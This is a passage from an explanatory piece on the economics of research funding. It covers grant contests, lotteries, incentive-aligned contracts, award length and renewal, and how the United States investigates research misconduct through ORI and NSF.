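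*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* reports a weaker effect in a larger replication, which covers 14 programs at six funders in Europe and North America. Near the cutoff, 20% of funded applicants won a later grant, compared with 18% of unfunded ones. Here too, winners seemed to do better mainly because they applied again more often, and reviewers did not clearly favor them.

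Even a small effect of this kind makes adverse selection harder to manage, because funders treat past grants as evidence of ability and some of that evidence reflects earlier luck. The problem may grow if AI-written applications push panels to rely more on track records, as Trattner and LaRosa (2026) expect in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*. As a cheap partial remedy, Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came.

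### What the competition costs

The selection model leaves out the time researchers spend preparing proposals. Faculty surveyed at leading US universities spent 19% of their available research time on this, according to Gross and Bergstrom (2019) in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*.

Gross, a statistician, and Bergstrom, a biologist, model grant applications as a contest. Each scientist knows the value of their own idea and decides how much effort to put into the proposal. Good ideas take less work to turn into strong proposals, so the strength of a proposal reveals something about the idea's value, which the funder cannot see directly. But the funder only wants the research, so the effort spent on proposals is wasted, except that writing may sharpen an idea a little.

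Suppose reviewers rank proposals perfectly. An applicant at the cutoff must write a proposal so strong that nobody with a slightly worse idea would bother to match it. That takes effort worth as much as the grant, so science gains nothing from funding this applicant. People with better ideas can write equally strong proposals with less effort, so the program's whole benefit comes from funding them.

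The table applies this reasoning to the values in Gross and Bergstrom's main example, in which projects are worth between 0.25 and 1. The last column adds a career reward of 0.25, such as prestige or promotion, which benefits the winner but not the funder.

| Share of projects funded | Average value of a funded project | Effort wasted per funded project | Net gain | Net gain with career reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
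| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.04 |

A choosier funder gets better projects, but the waste grows faster. With the career reward and a 15% payline, the program does more harm than good, and science would be better off if the funder picked researchers at random. Gross and Bergstrom chose these values for illustration and did not estimate them from data, but the decline at very low paylines does not depend on the particular numbers.

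Unreliable reviewers help by reducing the effort spent on applications. If a panel cannot tell an excellent proposal from a superb one, applicants have less reason to spend another month polishing theirs.

The model has some real-world support. In 2014 Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of its application for project grants, and researchers then spent more time on their proposals. This makes sense if applicants decide how hard to work based on the prize and the competition, but it is only one case, and they may also have needed extra time to learn the new form.

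### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough to fund, and the funder picks among those at random. Fang and colleagues favor this approach for NIH and suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% of proposals and let the agency choose among them at random or according to its priorities.

In the contest model, a lottery's efficiency depends on how many proposals qualify, not on how many win. Suppose 45% qualify and the lottery funds a third of those. Qualifying is then worth a third as much as a certain grant, so applicants put in about a third of the effort they would if every qualifier won. More people apply than in a contest that funds the top 15%, but the waste per funded project falls from 0.63 to 0.38. The net gain rises from 0.18 to 0.28, even though the average funded project is worth less.

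In the selection model, suppose three reviewers, each with a reliability of 0.24, together pick the top 30% of applicants and the funder chooses a third of those by lottery. The expected quality of the funded set is 0.81, compared with 1.22 if the funder simply funded the top 10%. The funder therefore loses a third of the gain from review, and whether that is worthwhile depends on whether applicants really do write less.

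Several funders have tried awarding grants by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council uses one for its Explorer Grants, and the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany has used one for riskier, exploratory research. The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, began a trial with its Small Research Grants in 2022. In 2019, Gross and Bergstrom knew of no study that had compared the efficiency of lotteries and ordinary competitions.

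These programs may not be a good guide to larger ones, because a biologist who loses an R01 may have to dismiss staff, while a historian who loses a draw for a few thousand pounds can try again next year. A wider mix of winners, which many supporters of lotteries hope for, would not show that the research had improved.

Lotteries offer a better way to study grants. Among qualifying proposals, only chance determines which are funded, so a later difference between winners and losers shows what the money achieved. If the funder records reviewers' rankings before the draw, it can also check whether highly ranked winners do better than low-ranked ones. This would partly solve the problem that funded projects usually have a narrow range of scores, because the draw would fund some that reviewers had ranked well below the usual cutoff.

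One argument against lotteries is that they discard the information in reviewers' scores, which have low reliability but still carry some information. Reviewers may be good at spotting a few outstanding proposals. In Fang's data, grants at the 2nd percentile or better earned significantly more citations than the rest. A funder could fund the top proposals directly and draw lots for the middle group. Gross and Bergstrom analyze a similar design, in which proposals in better tiers get better odds, and find that its value and waste fall between those of a contest and a simple lottery.

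Applicants may also respond to a lottery in ways that the contest model leaves out. A lottery might attract people with unconventional ideas or put off researchers who usually win. It also rewards submitting several adequate proposals instead of one good one, so the funder would need to limit entries.

Finally, lotteries are hard to defend in public, and Gross and Bergstrom concede that they may be politically untenable. A minister who has to explain a failed project can point to the experts who chose it, but has little defense if it was chosen at random. Few voters can see that the present system already involves a lot of luck.

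### Contracts that make applicants reveal what they know

Scientists often know better than any reviewer whether their own idea is likely to work. Lotteries don't directly use this knowledge, and proposals reveal it only with great effort. Economists and statisticians have designed contracts that could reveal it with less effort by making weak projects unprofitable for the people who propose them.

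*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with drug approval. A company pays $10 million for a clinical trial. A useless drug has a 5% chance of passing, and an effective one has an 80% chance. The company knows whether its drug works, but the regulator does not.

If a trial costs $10 million and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing, a company with a useless drug would expect to lose $5 million when approval is worth $100 million, so it wouldn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company would expect to earn $50 million before the cost of the trial, so it would run it. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, about 56% of the approved drugs would then be useless. The regulator could deter these trials by reducing the chance that a useless drug passes to 0.5%, because the company would again expect to lose $5 million.

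The same test can therefore work well or badly depending on the prize. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) makes this point about ordinary statistical tests in general, which do not deter someone who knows that the treatment is a placebo.

Bates and colleagues generalize the example. The applicant chooses from a menu of contracts, then pays for the trial and receives a license to earn up to an amount that depends on the evidence. The menu is "incentive-aligned" if nobody with a useless product can expect to earn more than the trial costs.

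Every contract under which a company with a useless drug cannot expect to profit corresponds to an e-value, a measure of evidence that works like a bet. Suppose you stake $1 against the claim that a drug is useless. The payout is an e-value if it averages no more than $1 when the drug really is useless. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing its trial, a bet that pays $20 when the drug passes averages exactly $1. If the trial costs the company $10 million, the same bet corresponds to a license worth up to $200 million. A company with a useless drug can then only break even on average, while one with an effective drug can expect to make $150 million. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the framework to adaptive experiments.

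Applicants rarely know for certain whether their idea works. Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, assume that applicants know only the odds that it does. They design menus of contracts, each with its own entry cost, standard of proof and reward, so that an applicant's choice reveals those odds.

A research funder could learn something about a project just by letting the researchers choose how they are paid. For example, it might offer a battery laboratory either $100,000 outright or $50,000 plus another $150,000 if an independent test confirms the promised performance. A laboratory that cares only about the expected payment will take the second offer if it thinks its chance of success is above one in three.

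But the first offer also attracts people who expect to fail, because they get $100,000 for nothing. In the drug example, the company pays for its own trial, so it risks losing that money if it bluffs. A grant applicant risks little beyond the time spent on the proposal. Funders could ask for a deposit or a contribution from the university, but that would favor rich institutions. Researchers who dislike risk might also turn down the second offer even when their chances are good.

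Like pay for results in Holmström's model, these contracts need an outcome that somebody can verify, which basic research rarely produces. Even where a test exists, a large reward for passing it gives the researcher a reason to cheat. Bates and colleagues leave out hidden actions that could change the result.

A funder that cannot pay for results may still be able to use competition to get better proposals. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) models a grant agency whose applicants each have several ideas and prefer to propose the ones that suit them. Suppose one laboratory has an idea worth 9 to the agency and another worth 6, and would rather work on the second. If it knows that a rival can offer an idea worth 7, it has to propose the better one to win.

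Competition among applicants works best when they have similar abilities and know what their rivals can offer. If one laboratory is far ahead of the others, it can propose almost anything and still win, unless the agency knows enough about the field to set a minimum standard.

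## How do the terms of a grant change what researchers do?

Once a funder has chosen a researcher, it faces moral hazard, because it usually pays in advance and rarely sees how the researcher spends each month. But it sets the terms of the award, including how long the money lasts, whether the researcher can change plans and what the researcher must do to get more funding.

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and told him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. NIH awarded the grant, and Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third project anyway. Within four years he had strong evidence that the method could work. NIH renewed the grant, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize.

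*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) begins with the story of Capecchi, who ignored NIH's advice. What he did was much like the bootstrapping that Guston described, and NIH was lucky that he disobeyed. Capecchi later wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if he had lacked good data in time. Other researchers presumably took similar advice, or ignored it and failed, and their stories are harder to find.

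### What an early review misses

Holmström's model showed why paying for results, the obvious remedy for moral hazard, is expensive when results depend so much on luck. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, found another problem with paying for results, which remains even if the agent doesn't mind risk and both sides can see immediately whether the work succeeded.

In Manso's model, an agent works for two periods. In each one the agent can shirk, use a known method or explore a new one, and the principal sees only whether the work succeeds. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a chemist knows a method that succeeds half the time. A new method has a 0.4 probability of being good, in which case it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it succeeds 10% of the time. Its chance of success in the first period is

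0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

which is worse than 0.50. But the first attempt also teaches the chemist something. If it succeeds, the new method is probably good, and its chance of succeeding again rises to about 0.79. If it fails, the chemist can go back to the known method. The expected number of successes over both periods is

0.42 + (0.42 × 0.79) + (0.58 × 0.50) = 1.04

compared with 1.00 for using the known method twice. A funder that compares the two plans after one period will therefore choose the worse one. With more time, exploring looks better still. Over five periods it yields at least 2.90 successes, compared with 2.50.

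If the funder instead ends the grant when the first attempt fails, either plan yields 0.75 successes on average, so exploring no longer has an advantage. Exploring also carries a 58% chance of losing the grant, compared with 50% for the known method. A chemist with staff to pay will probably choose the known method.

Bonuses for success do less damage, provided they don't favor early success too heavily. If both methods take the same effort, the chemist will explore unless an early success pays more than one and a half times as much as a later one.

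The funder cannot see which method the chemist used, but the order of the results gives some clues.

| First period | Second period | Probability if the chemist sticks to the known method | Probability if the chemist explores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 25% | 33% |
| Success | Failure | 25% | 9% |
| Failure | Success | 25% | 29% |
| Failure | Failure | 25% | 29% |

An early success followed by a failure is the best sign that the chemist played it safe; even two failures are better evidence of exploration than that. With numbers like these, Manso's cheapest contract for encouraging exploration pays only for success in the second period. If the new method is less likely to work, the contract may also pay for an early failure. Because the chemist could then collect that payment by doing nothing, the contract must add a large reward for lasting success.

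The funder also has to keep its promise of continued funding. After a bad first period it may want to give the remaining money to someone else, and a researcher who expects this has less reason to explore. Manso shows that a series of short contracts can motivate routine work as well as one long contract. Short contracts make exploration more expensive to motivate, and sometimes impossible. The yearly reviews in the 2025 executive order therefore discourage exploration even if agencies never end a grant early, because researchers have to allow for the possibility.

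Ederer and Manso (2011), in *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested these ideas in a laboratory experiment in which people searched for a good business strategy. Those whose pay scheme did not penalize early failure and rewarded later success explored more than those on a fixed wage or ordinary pay for performance, and were more likely to find a new strategy. The published version also reports evidence that the threat of termination can discourage innovation and that a payment on dismissal can reduce this effect. A short business game is weak evidence about scientific careers, but it separates the effect of the pay scheme from the effect of people's talent, which is very hard to do with real grants.

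### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

Azoulay and colleagues looked for the same effect among working biologists. They compared NIH grantees with investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American non-profit funder. At the time, a typical NIH grant funded a specific project for three to five years. HHMI usually appointed people for five years, renewed most of them at least once and let them change direction when an idea failed. Its investigators submitted only their five best papers for review, and those who lost their appointments received two more years of funding while they looked for other support.

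HHMI was more forgiving at first, ending 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% at the second. A better publication record significantly improved an investigator's chances at the second review but not at the first.

A fair comparison was difficult because HHMI investigators were already outstanding when HHMI chose them. The study began with 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. These prizes were small, so the winners still needed other grants, mostly from NIH. The researchers dropped four HHMI investigators whose records were too strong for any prizewinner to match, and 45 prizewinners whom HHMI would almost certainly not have appointed. They gave more weight to the remaining prizewinners who resembled HHMI investigators in their major papers, NIH funding, career age, gender and type of laboratory.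 They then compared how much each group's output changed.

An HHMI appointment was associated with 39% more papers, 55% more papers in the top 5% by citations and almost twice as many in the top 1%. It was also associated with 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. The extra flops make it less likely that HHMI simply picked rising stars, because that should have increased hits but probably not failures. HHMI investigators also moved further from their old topics. Their output pulled ahead only after four or five years, so a review after three would have missed the difference.

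The study could not rule out that HHMI's judges were good at spotting people who were about to branch out anyway. It also could not separate the effect of long awards from that of the other things HHMI provided, such as detailed feedback and a lot of money. Per dollar, HHMI investigators published no more papers than NIH-funded researchers. Everyone in the study was exceptional, and the same freedom might produce more idleness, or just more failures, among ordinary researchers.

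### What the funder has to judge

*Principals, agents and contracts* argued that all research awards are contracts that delegate resources. However, awards differ in what the funder must be able to judge, and when.

| Award | What the funder must judge | When | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project grant | Whether a plan is promising | Before the work | Researchers propose safe plans, or work they have nearly finished |
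| Long award to a person | Whether the researcher is good | Before the work, then after several years | A bad choice wastes money for years |
| Milestone contract | Whether the work is on track | During the work | Managers stop projects that start slowly |
| Prize | Whether someone has reached a stated goal | After the work | Researchers must find the money to start |
| Renewal | Whether the last award produced good work | Between awards | Researchers choose work that will look good in time |

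Prizes require the funder to know the least about the researchers, but somebody has to define success in advance. This is easy for a mathematical theorem. The Wolfskehl Prize, established in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, went to Andrew Wiles in 1997. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) argue in *Designing Scientific Grants* that grants suit work where nobody can say beforehand what would count as success. Grants also pay for equipment and staff before there are any results.

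Reviewers of project grants must judge results that do not exist yet. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), an essay by a practitioner, argues that this pushes research toward whatever applicants can credibly promise, as successful proposals become templates for the next round. The essay offers observations rather than measurements, but its argument is consistent with Capecchi's experience, in which reviewers preferred the two projects that built on his earlier work.

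Milestone contracts are common at agencies modeled on the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. One of them is ARPA-E, which funds energy technology for the US Department of Energy. Its program managers follow projects closely and can change a project's goals or stop it. Close monitoring reduces the information asymmetry between the agency and the researchers, but only if the agency can hire managers who understand the work.

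Economic theory gives some support to milestones. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model by Brett Green and Curtis Taylor in which a researcher either works on a project or diverts the money. The funder does best to set a deadline and pay more for finishing early. If the project has an intermediate step that the funder cannot verify, the funder should set a soft deadline for that step and a hard one for the whole project. Manso warns against rewarding early success, but in his model the researcher decides what to try as well as whether to work. Deadlines therefore make more sense for building a better battery from known chemistry than for finding a new chemistry.

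There is some evidence that funding agencies can change what scientists study. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski et al., 2026) compared scientists funded by the Department of Energy and NSF with similar scientists who were not. After winning a grant, the funded scientists moved closer to its topic. The shift was largest for ARPA-E and smaller for NSF's general calls. ARPA-E tries to attract newcomers to clean energy, so its larger shift may be due more to recruiting than to its milestones. A change of topic also doesn't show that the research was good.

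### Do longer awards make researchers bolder?

HHMI has since extended its awards from five years to seven, arguing that stable support lets researchers take more risks. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) tested this claim by offering American professors hypothetical grants of random size and length and asking how their research would change.

Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure, which normally protects them from dismissal. An untenured professor with a seven-year grant may still face a tenure decision in year four. Larger grants led professors to expand existing projects rather than start new ones. A realistic change of 15–30% in a grant's size or length changed the probability that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

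On average, professors would give up only about $50,000 to extend a grant by a year. Myers and Tham conclude that the terms of a grant affect who applies more than how the winners behave. If so, some of HHMI's apparent success may come from attracting people who already wanted to explore, though this is less likely because universities nominated the candidates.

These were survey answers, and researchers may behave differently with real money. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarizes a 2022 study of the European Research Council that found nearly the opposite pattern. Early-career winners became more likely to do risky research than unsuccessful applicants, while advanced researchers did not. Perhaps a large European grant gives a young researcher some of the security that an American professor gets from tenure.

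NIH has tried something closer to the HHMI model. Since 2015 its general medical sciences institute, NIGMS, has offered an award that supports an investigator's laboratory rather than a single project. It generally lasts five years, according to NIGMS's *Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) (R35)*, and aims to provide more stability and flexibility. The neurology institute's version lasts eight years. In 2017 NIH funded 38% of applications for these awards, compared with 17% for the R01, according to AAMC's *NIH funds more long term grants*.

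There is little evidence on results. In 2022 the director of NIGMS presented unpublished data in which holders of the award had slightly more publications and citations than comparable R01 holders. The Good Science Project, which favors such awards, argues that short-term counts will miss the unusual discoveries that might appear after 20 years of greater freedom. The argument is plausible, but a funder that accepts it will have to wait 20 years to judge its program.

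### The hope of another grant

In Van der Meulen's game, the prospect of future grants can keep a scientist working without close monitoring. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model by Stephen Maurer and Suzanne Scotchmer in which the funder gives every first-time applicant a grant, then gives further grants only to those who delivered.

A researcher who shirks enjoys the grant once, which is worth v to them. A researcher who works also pays an effort cost of κ, but can win a grant whenever they have another good idea. If λ is the chance of having such an idea in each period and r is the rate at which the researcher discounts the future, it pays to work when

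λ ≥ rκ / (v − κ)

If a grant is worth 3, the work costs 2 and the discount rate is 0.1, researchers with at least a 20% chance of a good idea in each period will work. The others take one grant, produce nothing and drop out. Renewal therefore helps with adverse selection as well as moral hazard, because researchers who expect to run out of ideas reveal it by failing to deliver.

The model assumes that every productive researcher with a good idea gets funded. If only one in five good ideas were funded, and luck decided which, the threshold in this example would rise from 20% to 100%, so only someone certain to have a good idea in every period would work. Competition could instead encourage work if extra work improves a researcher's odds of funding, so a low success rate is most harmful when reviewers cannot tell good applications apart.

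American tenure provides a rough test, because it removes most of the threat of dismissal but not the need for grants. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng et al., 2024) followed 12,611 professors from five years before tenure to five years after. Publication rates rose steeply and usually peaked just before tenure. They then stayed high in fields that rely on laboratories and grants, such as biology and chemistry, but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science.

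The need to renew grants could explain why laboratory scientists kept working. But those scientists also lead teams of students and junior researchers, who have their own reasons to publish. Hardly anyone in any field stopped publishing, so reputation, habit or curiosity must also play a part. Job security seemed to encourage exploration too. After tenure, professors' papers combined earlier research in more unusual ways, but fewer became highly cited. The study is correlational, though Tripodi and colleagues found no similar break in output among comparable researchers outside the tenure system.

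Renewal has a drawback that Manso's model would predict. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 funding periods of R01 and equivalent grants between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

| Sign of risk | How much lower the renewal rate was for the riskiest grants |
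|---|---|
| Papers that were either big hits or failures | 9.5 percentage points |
| Papers that disrupted earlier work | 11.1 points |
| A move away from the investigator's own past work | 6.9 points |
| A topic far from what others in the field were studying | 4.0 points |

The penalty was larger for new investigators, who are harmed most by losing a grant. Novelty on its own was associated with more renewals, so reviewers seem to like new ideas as long as they look safe.

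Some penalty for risk may be sensible, since a funder shouldn't keep paying for every risky project that fails. But when NIH renewed riskier grants, patents cited the resulting papers more often, which suggests that reviewers may have been too strict. Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk as a choice the investigator makes in advance, but they had to infer it from the published papers. They also had no data on applications that NIH did not fund.

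None of these studies compares renewal directly with monitoring. Renewal probably deters idleness more cheaply, because reviewers can look at the last grant's results when judging the next proposal, while auditing spending requires separate staff. But renewal does little to reduce caution and may well encourage it, and it can tempt a desperate researcher to fake results. It is also less effective when researchers can turn to other funders, as Shove's *Principals, agents and research programmes* reports they do.

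Renewal matters most to researchers with no other money from the same funder. NIH (2026) classifies investigators as "at-risk" if they have held a substantial NIH award but will have no NIH funding the next year unless a current application succeeds. Their odds have worsened. AONL, an association of nurse leaders, reports in *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* that the number of researchers winning R01s fell from 7,720 in 2024 to 5,885 in 2025, and that the funding rate for established investigators fell from 27% to 20%.

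Part of the decline probably comes from a policy that makes NIH pay for multiyear grants in a lump sum. In Manso's terms, this should make the funder's promise more credible to the winners, who no longer depend on next year's budget. But it leaves less money for new awards, so everyone else has less reason to expect renewal.

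## How does the United States police research fraud?

A scientist whose next grant depends on a good result may be tempted to make one up. The funder is unlikely to notice, because it sees reports and papers but rarely the notebooks behind them. In American medical research, the government leaves most of the investigation to the university that employs the scientist, and a small federal office checks the university's work.

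### How self-regulation lost credibility

In 1981 Albert Gore, then a congressman from Tennessee, held hearings on "Fraud in Biomedical Research". Four widely publicized cases helped prompt them, according to the National Academies' *Responsible Science* (1993). One witness was John Long, a pathologist who had resigned from Massachusetts General Hospital after admitting he had made up data. At the same hearings, Philip Handler gave his assurance that scientists could correct themselves.

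NIH had no central office for complaints until 1986, when it gave the job to its Institutional Liaison Office, according to *The Beginning*, by the Office of Research Integrity (ORI). In March 1989 the Public Health Service, the part of the health department that includes NIH, created two offices to deal with misconduct, one inside NIH and one outside it. This began to move misconduct cases away from the agencies that fund the research, which have their own reasons to avoid a scandal. In May 1992 the department merged the two offices into ORI, outside NIH. Later that year, after complaints about unfair procedures, the department gave accused scientists the right to a hearing.

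### The Imanishi-Kari case

The case that most shaped these offices began in 1986, when the journal *Cell* published a paper on the immune systems of genetically altered mice. Its authors included Thereza Imanishi-Kari, an immunologist at MIT, and David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate. Margot O'Toole, a junior researcher in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, could not repeat some of the work. She then found notebook pages that did not seem to support the published claims.

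O'Toole at first alleged error rather than fraud. Scientists at MIT and at Tufts, where Imanishi-Kari was moving, briefly looked into the complaint and found no misconduct. An NIH panel later found mistakes but no fraud. Representative John Dingell held hearings and had the Secret Service examine the notebooks. Its analysts concluded that some pages were newer than they should have been.

A draft report from the office inside NIH, leaked to the press in 1991, concluded that Imanishi-Kari had fabricated data. Baltimore, who had defended her, resigned as president of Rockefeller University at the end of that year. In 1994 ORI found her guilty on 19 charges and proposed to bar her from federal funding for ten years. She appealed, and in June 1996, after weeks of testimony, a panel of the health department's appeals board ruled that ORI had not proved any of the charges.

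Reaching that answer took ten years. Imanishi-Kari was under suspicion for most of that time, and O'Toole spent part of it answering phones at her brother's moving company. The universities' inquiries were quick and informal. The federal offices took much longer and still failed to prove their case, since messy notebooks look much the same whether their owner is careless or dishonest.

### An office that answers to both sides

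Guston counts ORI among the boundary organizations because it serves both Congress and scientists. Congress gets officials outside the laboratory who can check whether an investigation was sound. Scientists get a definition of misconduct that excludes ordinary mistakes and investigations that include people who understand the work.

Guston compares monitoring by a patron to fire insurance, where insurers deter arson by employing investigators to find out how fires started. The comparison slightly overstates ORI's role, because ORI usually reviews a report written by the accused researcher's institution instead of sending its own investigator.

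### What counts as misconduct

Research misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research, and it excludes honest error and differences of opinion, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Research misconduct* (2024). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Research misconduct* (2020) explains the three terms:

- fabrication is making up data or results and recording or reporting them;
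- falsification is manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research;
- plagiarism is taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without giving appropriate credit.

A finding of misconduct also requires that the scientist departed significantly from the accepted practices of the field, and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, according to *Subpart A—General* in the eCFR, the online version of the rules. The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not.

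Suppose a biologist publishes a result from the wrong tube. If she mixed up two labels, she made an honest error. If she knew that the labels were unreliable and published anyway, a committee might call her reckless, and if she switched them to get a better result, she falsified the data. The paper is equally wrong in all three cases, so the committee has to work out what she knew. The university or the government must prove its case, and the committee must consider credible evidence of honest error. If she destroyed records after hearing of the allegation, that counts as evidence against her.

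The rules generally cover only misconduct that occurred in the six years before someone reported it. They also cover older misconduct if the scientist has since cited or reused the disputed work for their own potential benefit, or if the misconduct could harm public health or safety.

The definition also covers grant applications, whether or not the government funds them. The Office of Research Integrity's *ORI Updates* describes a recent case in which a former assistant professor in Oklahoma committed misconduct in research used in two applications. But the definition leaves out a lot of poor science, including honest work that nobody can repeat.

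### From an allegation to a sanction

The procedure is in Part 93 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Suppose a postdoc tells her university that a professor has used one image to represent two experiments. The table shows what happens next. The university's part comes from the eCFR's *Subpart C—Responsibilities of Institutions*.

| Stage | Who decides | Main question | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
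| Assessment | University's research integrity officer | Is the allegation credible, specific and covered by the rules? | None, but must be prompt |
| Inquiry | The officer or a committee | Might there be something to it? | 90 days |
| Investigation | A committee with scientific expertise | Did someone commit misconduct, and in what state of mind? | 180 days, including the university's decision |
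| University's decision | A senior official | Does the university find misconduct? | Within the same 180 days |
| Federal review | ORI | Was the investigation sound, and should the government make its own finding? | None |
| Appeal | An administrative law judge | Was ORI's finding reasonable? | 30 days to appeal; normally 60 days to rule after the last submission |

Once the officer decides on an inquiry, the university must promptly secure the laboratory's records. If possible, it should do this before or when it tells the professor, so that nobody can tamper with the evidence. The inquiry decides only whether to investigate, not whether anyone is guilty. The university does not have to tell the postdoc the outcome.

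In the investigation, the committee must interview the professor, the postdoc and other available witnesses, and record and transcribe what they say. The professor sees the draft report and the evidence behind it, and has 30 days to comment. A senior official then makes the decision. The university sends the whole record to ORI after any internal appeal is over.

ORI can ask for more work, do its own analysis, close the case, settle it or make a finding. The eCFR's *Subpart D—Responsibilities of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* lists possible sanctions, including a reprimand, supervision of the scientist's grants, a ban on advising the Public Health Service and the suspension or termination of a grant. The department can also try to recover the money. Debarment, a ban on federal funding, requires a separate process. The sanctions are officially "remedial" rather than punitive,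 which fits a system meant to protect grants but makes them a weaker threat.

If the professor appeals, the judge considers only whether the finding was reasonable and free of material errors of law or fact. The judge's ruling is a recommendation to the department's Assistant Secretary for Health, who can change or reject it, according to the eCFR's *Subpart E—Opportunity To Contest ORI Findings of Research Misconduct*. The department that made the accusation therefore makes the final decision, unless the professor goes to court.

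### What changed in January 2026

The health department published these revised rules in 2024, and institutions had to follow them from January 1, 2026. HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) explains that the department extended the limit on inquiries from 60 to 90 days after institutions asked for more flexibility. The limit on investigations rose from 120 days (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014) to 180. Universities may also add suspects to a case without opening a new inquiry for each.

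The change to appeals matters more. A judge used to hold a hearing and weigh the evidence afresh, much as the panel did for Imanishi-Kari. Now the judge reviews the record ORI compiled, and neither side has a right to add to it or demand documents from the other. This should be faster and cheaper. It also makes a reversal like the one in 1996 less likely, because a judge who would have decided differently might still have to accept ORI's finding as reasonable. The accused can give ORI information before it closes the record, so having a good lawyer early is now very important.

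Universities had a large influence on the revision. Of the 169 institutions and individuals who sent in distinct comments, 123 were institutions. ORI had proposed that it could publish notices of university investigations that did not lead to a federal finding, but it dropped the idea after many commenters objected, citing confidentiality and regulatory overreach. As a result, outsiders still cannot easily see how often universities find misconduct or how well they look for it, though there are good reasons to protect people whom the government has not found guilty.

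### How the National Science Foundation does it

NSF's inspector general handles the federal side of policing research fraud, reports to both Congress and the agency, and is independent of the officials who award grants. The inspector general investigates and recommends, a senior NSF official decides, and the accused can appeal to the director. Unlike ORI, the inspector general can issue subpoenas, and can also investigate both invented data and misspent money in the same case without handing it to another office.

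This separates the investigator from the judge more clearly than ORI's process does. The inspector general still usually lets the university investigate first, and steps in if the university does inadequate work or is too close to the case.

### The university investigates its own staff

The university is a sensible place to start an investigation because it employs the witnesses, can get to the notebooks the same day, and probably has someone on campus who understands the experiment. A federal office would need far more staff to do the same at thousands of institutions.

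A university that finds fraud may lose a star professor and the overhead payments on that professor's grants, may have to return money, and will get press coverage. So the university, as the government's agent for detecting fraud, has its own moral hazard, and it can shirk by accepting a plausible excuse.

Federal rules on conflicts of interest deal mainly with the individuals who handle a case. Universities must make sure that these people have no unresolved personal, professional or financial conflicts with the accused, the accuser or the witnesses. A committee can meet this requirement even if every member works for a university that would prefer to find no misconduct. The rules mention an institution's own conflict of interest only for small institutions, which may ask the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) for guidance. ORI issued new guidance on conflicts in September 2026, but it also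 concerns the officials and committee members who carry out the proceedings.

ORI can discipline universities by reprimanding them, monitoring them closely or having the health department take over a case. In the worst cases it can revoke the assurance that an institution needs to receive Public Health Service research money. That penalty is hard to use against a large medical school whose other scientists have done nothing wrong. In 2025 ORI managed more than 6,000 assurance records and handled 18 compliance reviews, according to the Office of Research Integrity's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

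### How likely must detection be?

Suppose a scientist gains G from a faked result if nobody finds out, and loses L if somebody does. If p is the chance of detection, cheating pays on average when (1 − p)G is greater than pL. The threat therefore deters a purely selfish scientist only if

L > G × (1 − p) / p

To deter fraud that has a 50% chance of detection, the loss from being caught only has to exceed the gain from getting away with it. At 10% the loss must be more than nine times the gain, and at 2% more than 49 times. If a faked result is worth $100,000 in salary and future grants, the loss at 2% would have to exceed $4.9 million, roughly what a professor on $160,000 a year earns in 30 years.

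The chance of detection is low partly because it depends on several steps. For example, if colleagues notice a faked result 40% of the time, report 25% of what they notice, and the university proves 20% of reported cases, the chance of detection is 2%. Doubling the reporting rate would raise it to 4% and reduce the loss needed to deter fraud from 49 times the gain to 24 times.

Heavier penalties can reduce the chance of detecting fraud, although they look like a cheaper solution. A postdoc may hesitate to report a supervisor if doing so would end the supervisor's career, and a committee may demand stronger evidence than the rules require.

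Delay also weakens the threat. To someone who discounts the future at 10% a year, a loss 15 years away matters about a quarter as much as one today. With a 2% chance of detection, that loss would have to be about 200 times the gain to deter fraud. Most scientists don't calculate like this, and the arithmetic applies only to the few who would cheat if they were certain to get away with it.

### How much fraud goes undetected?

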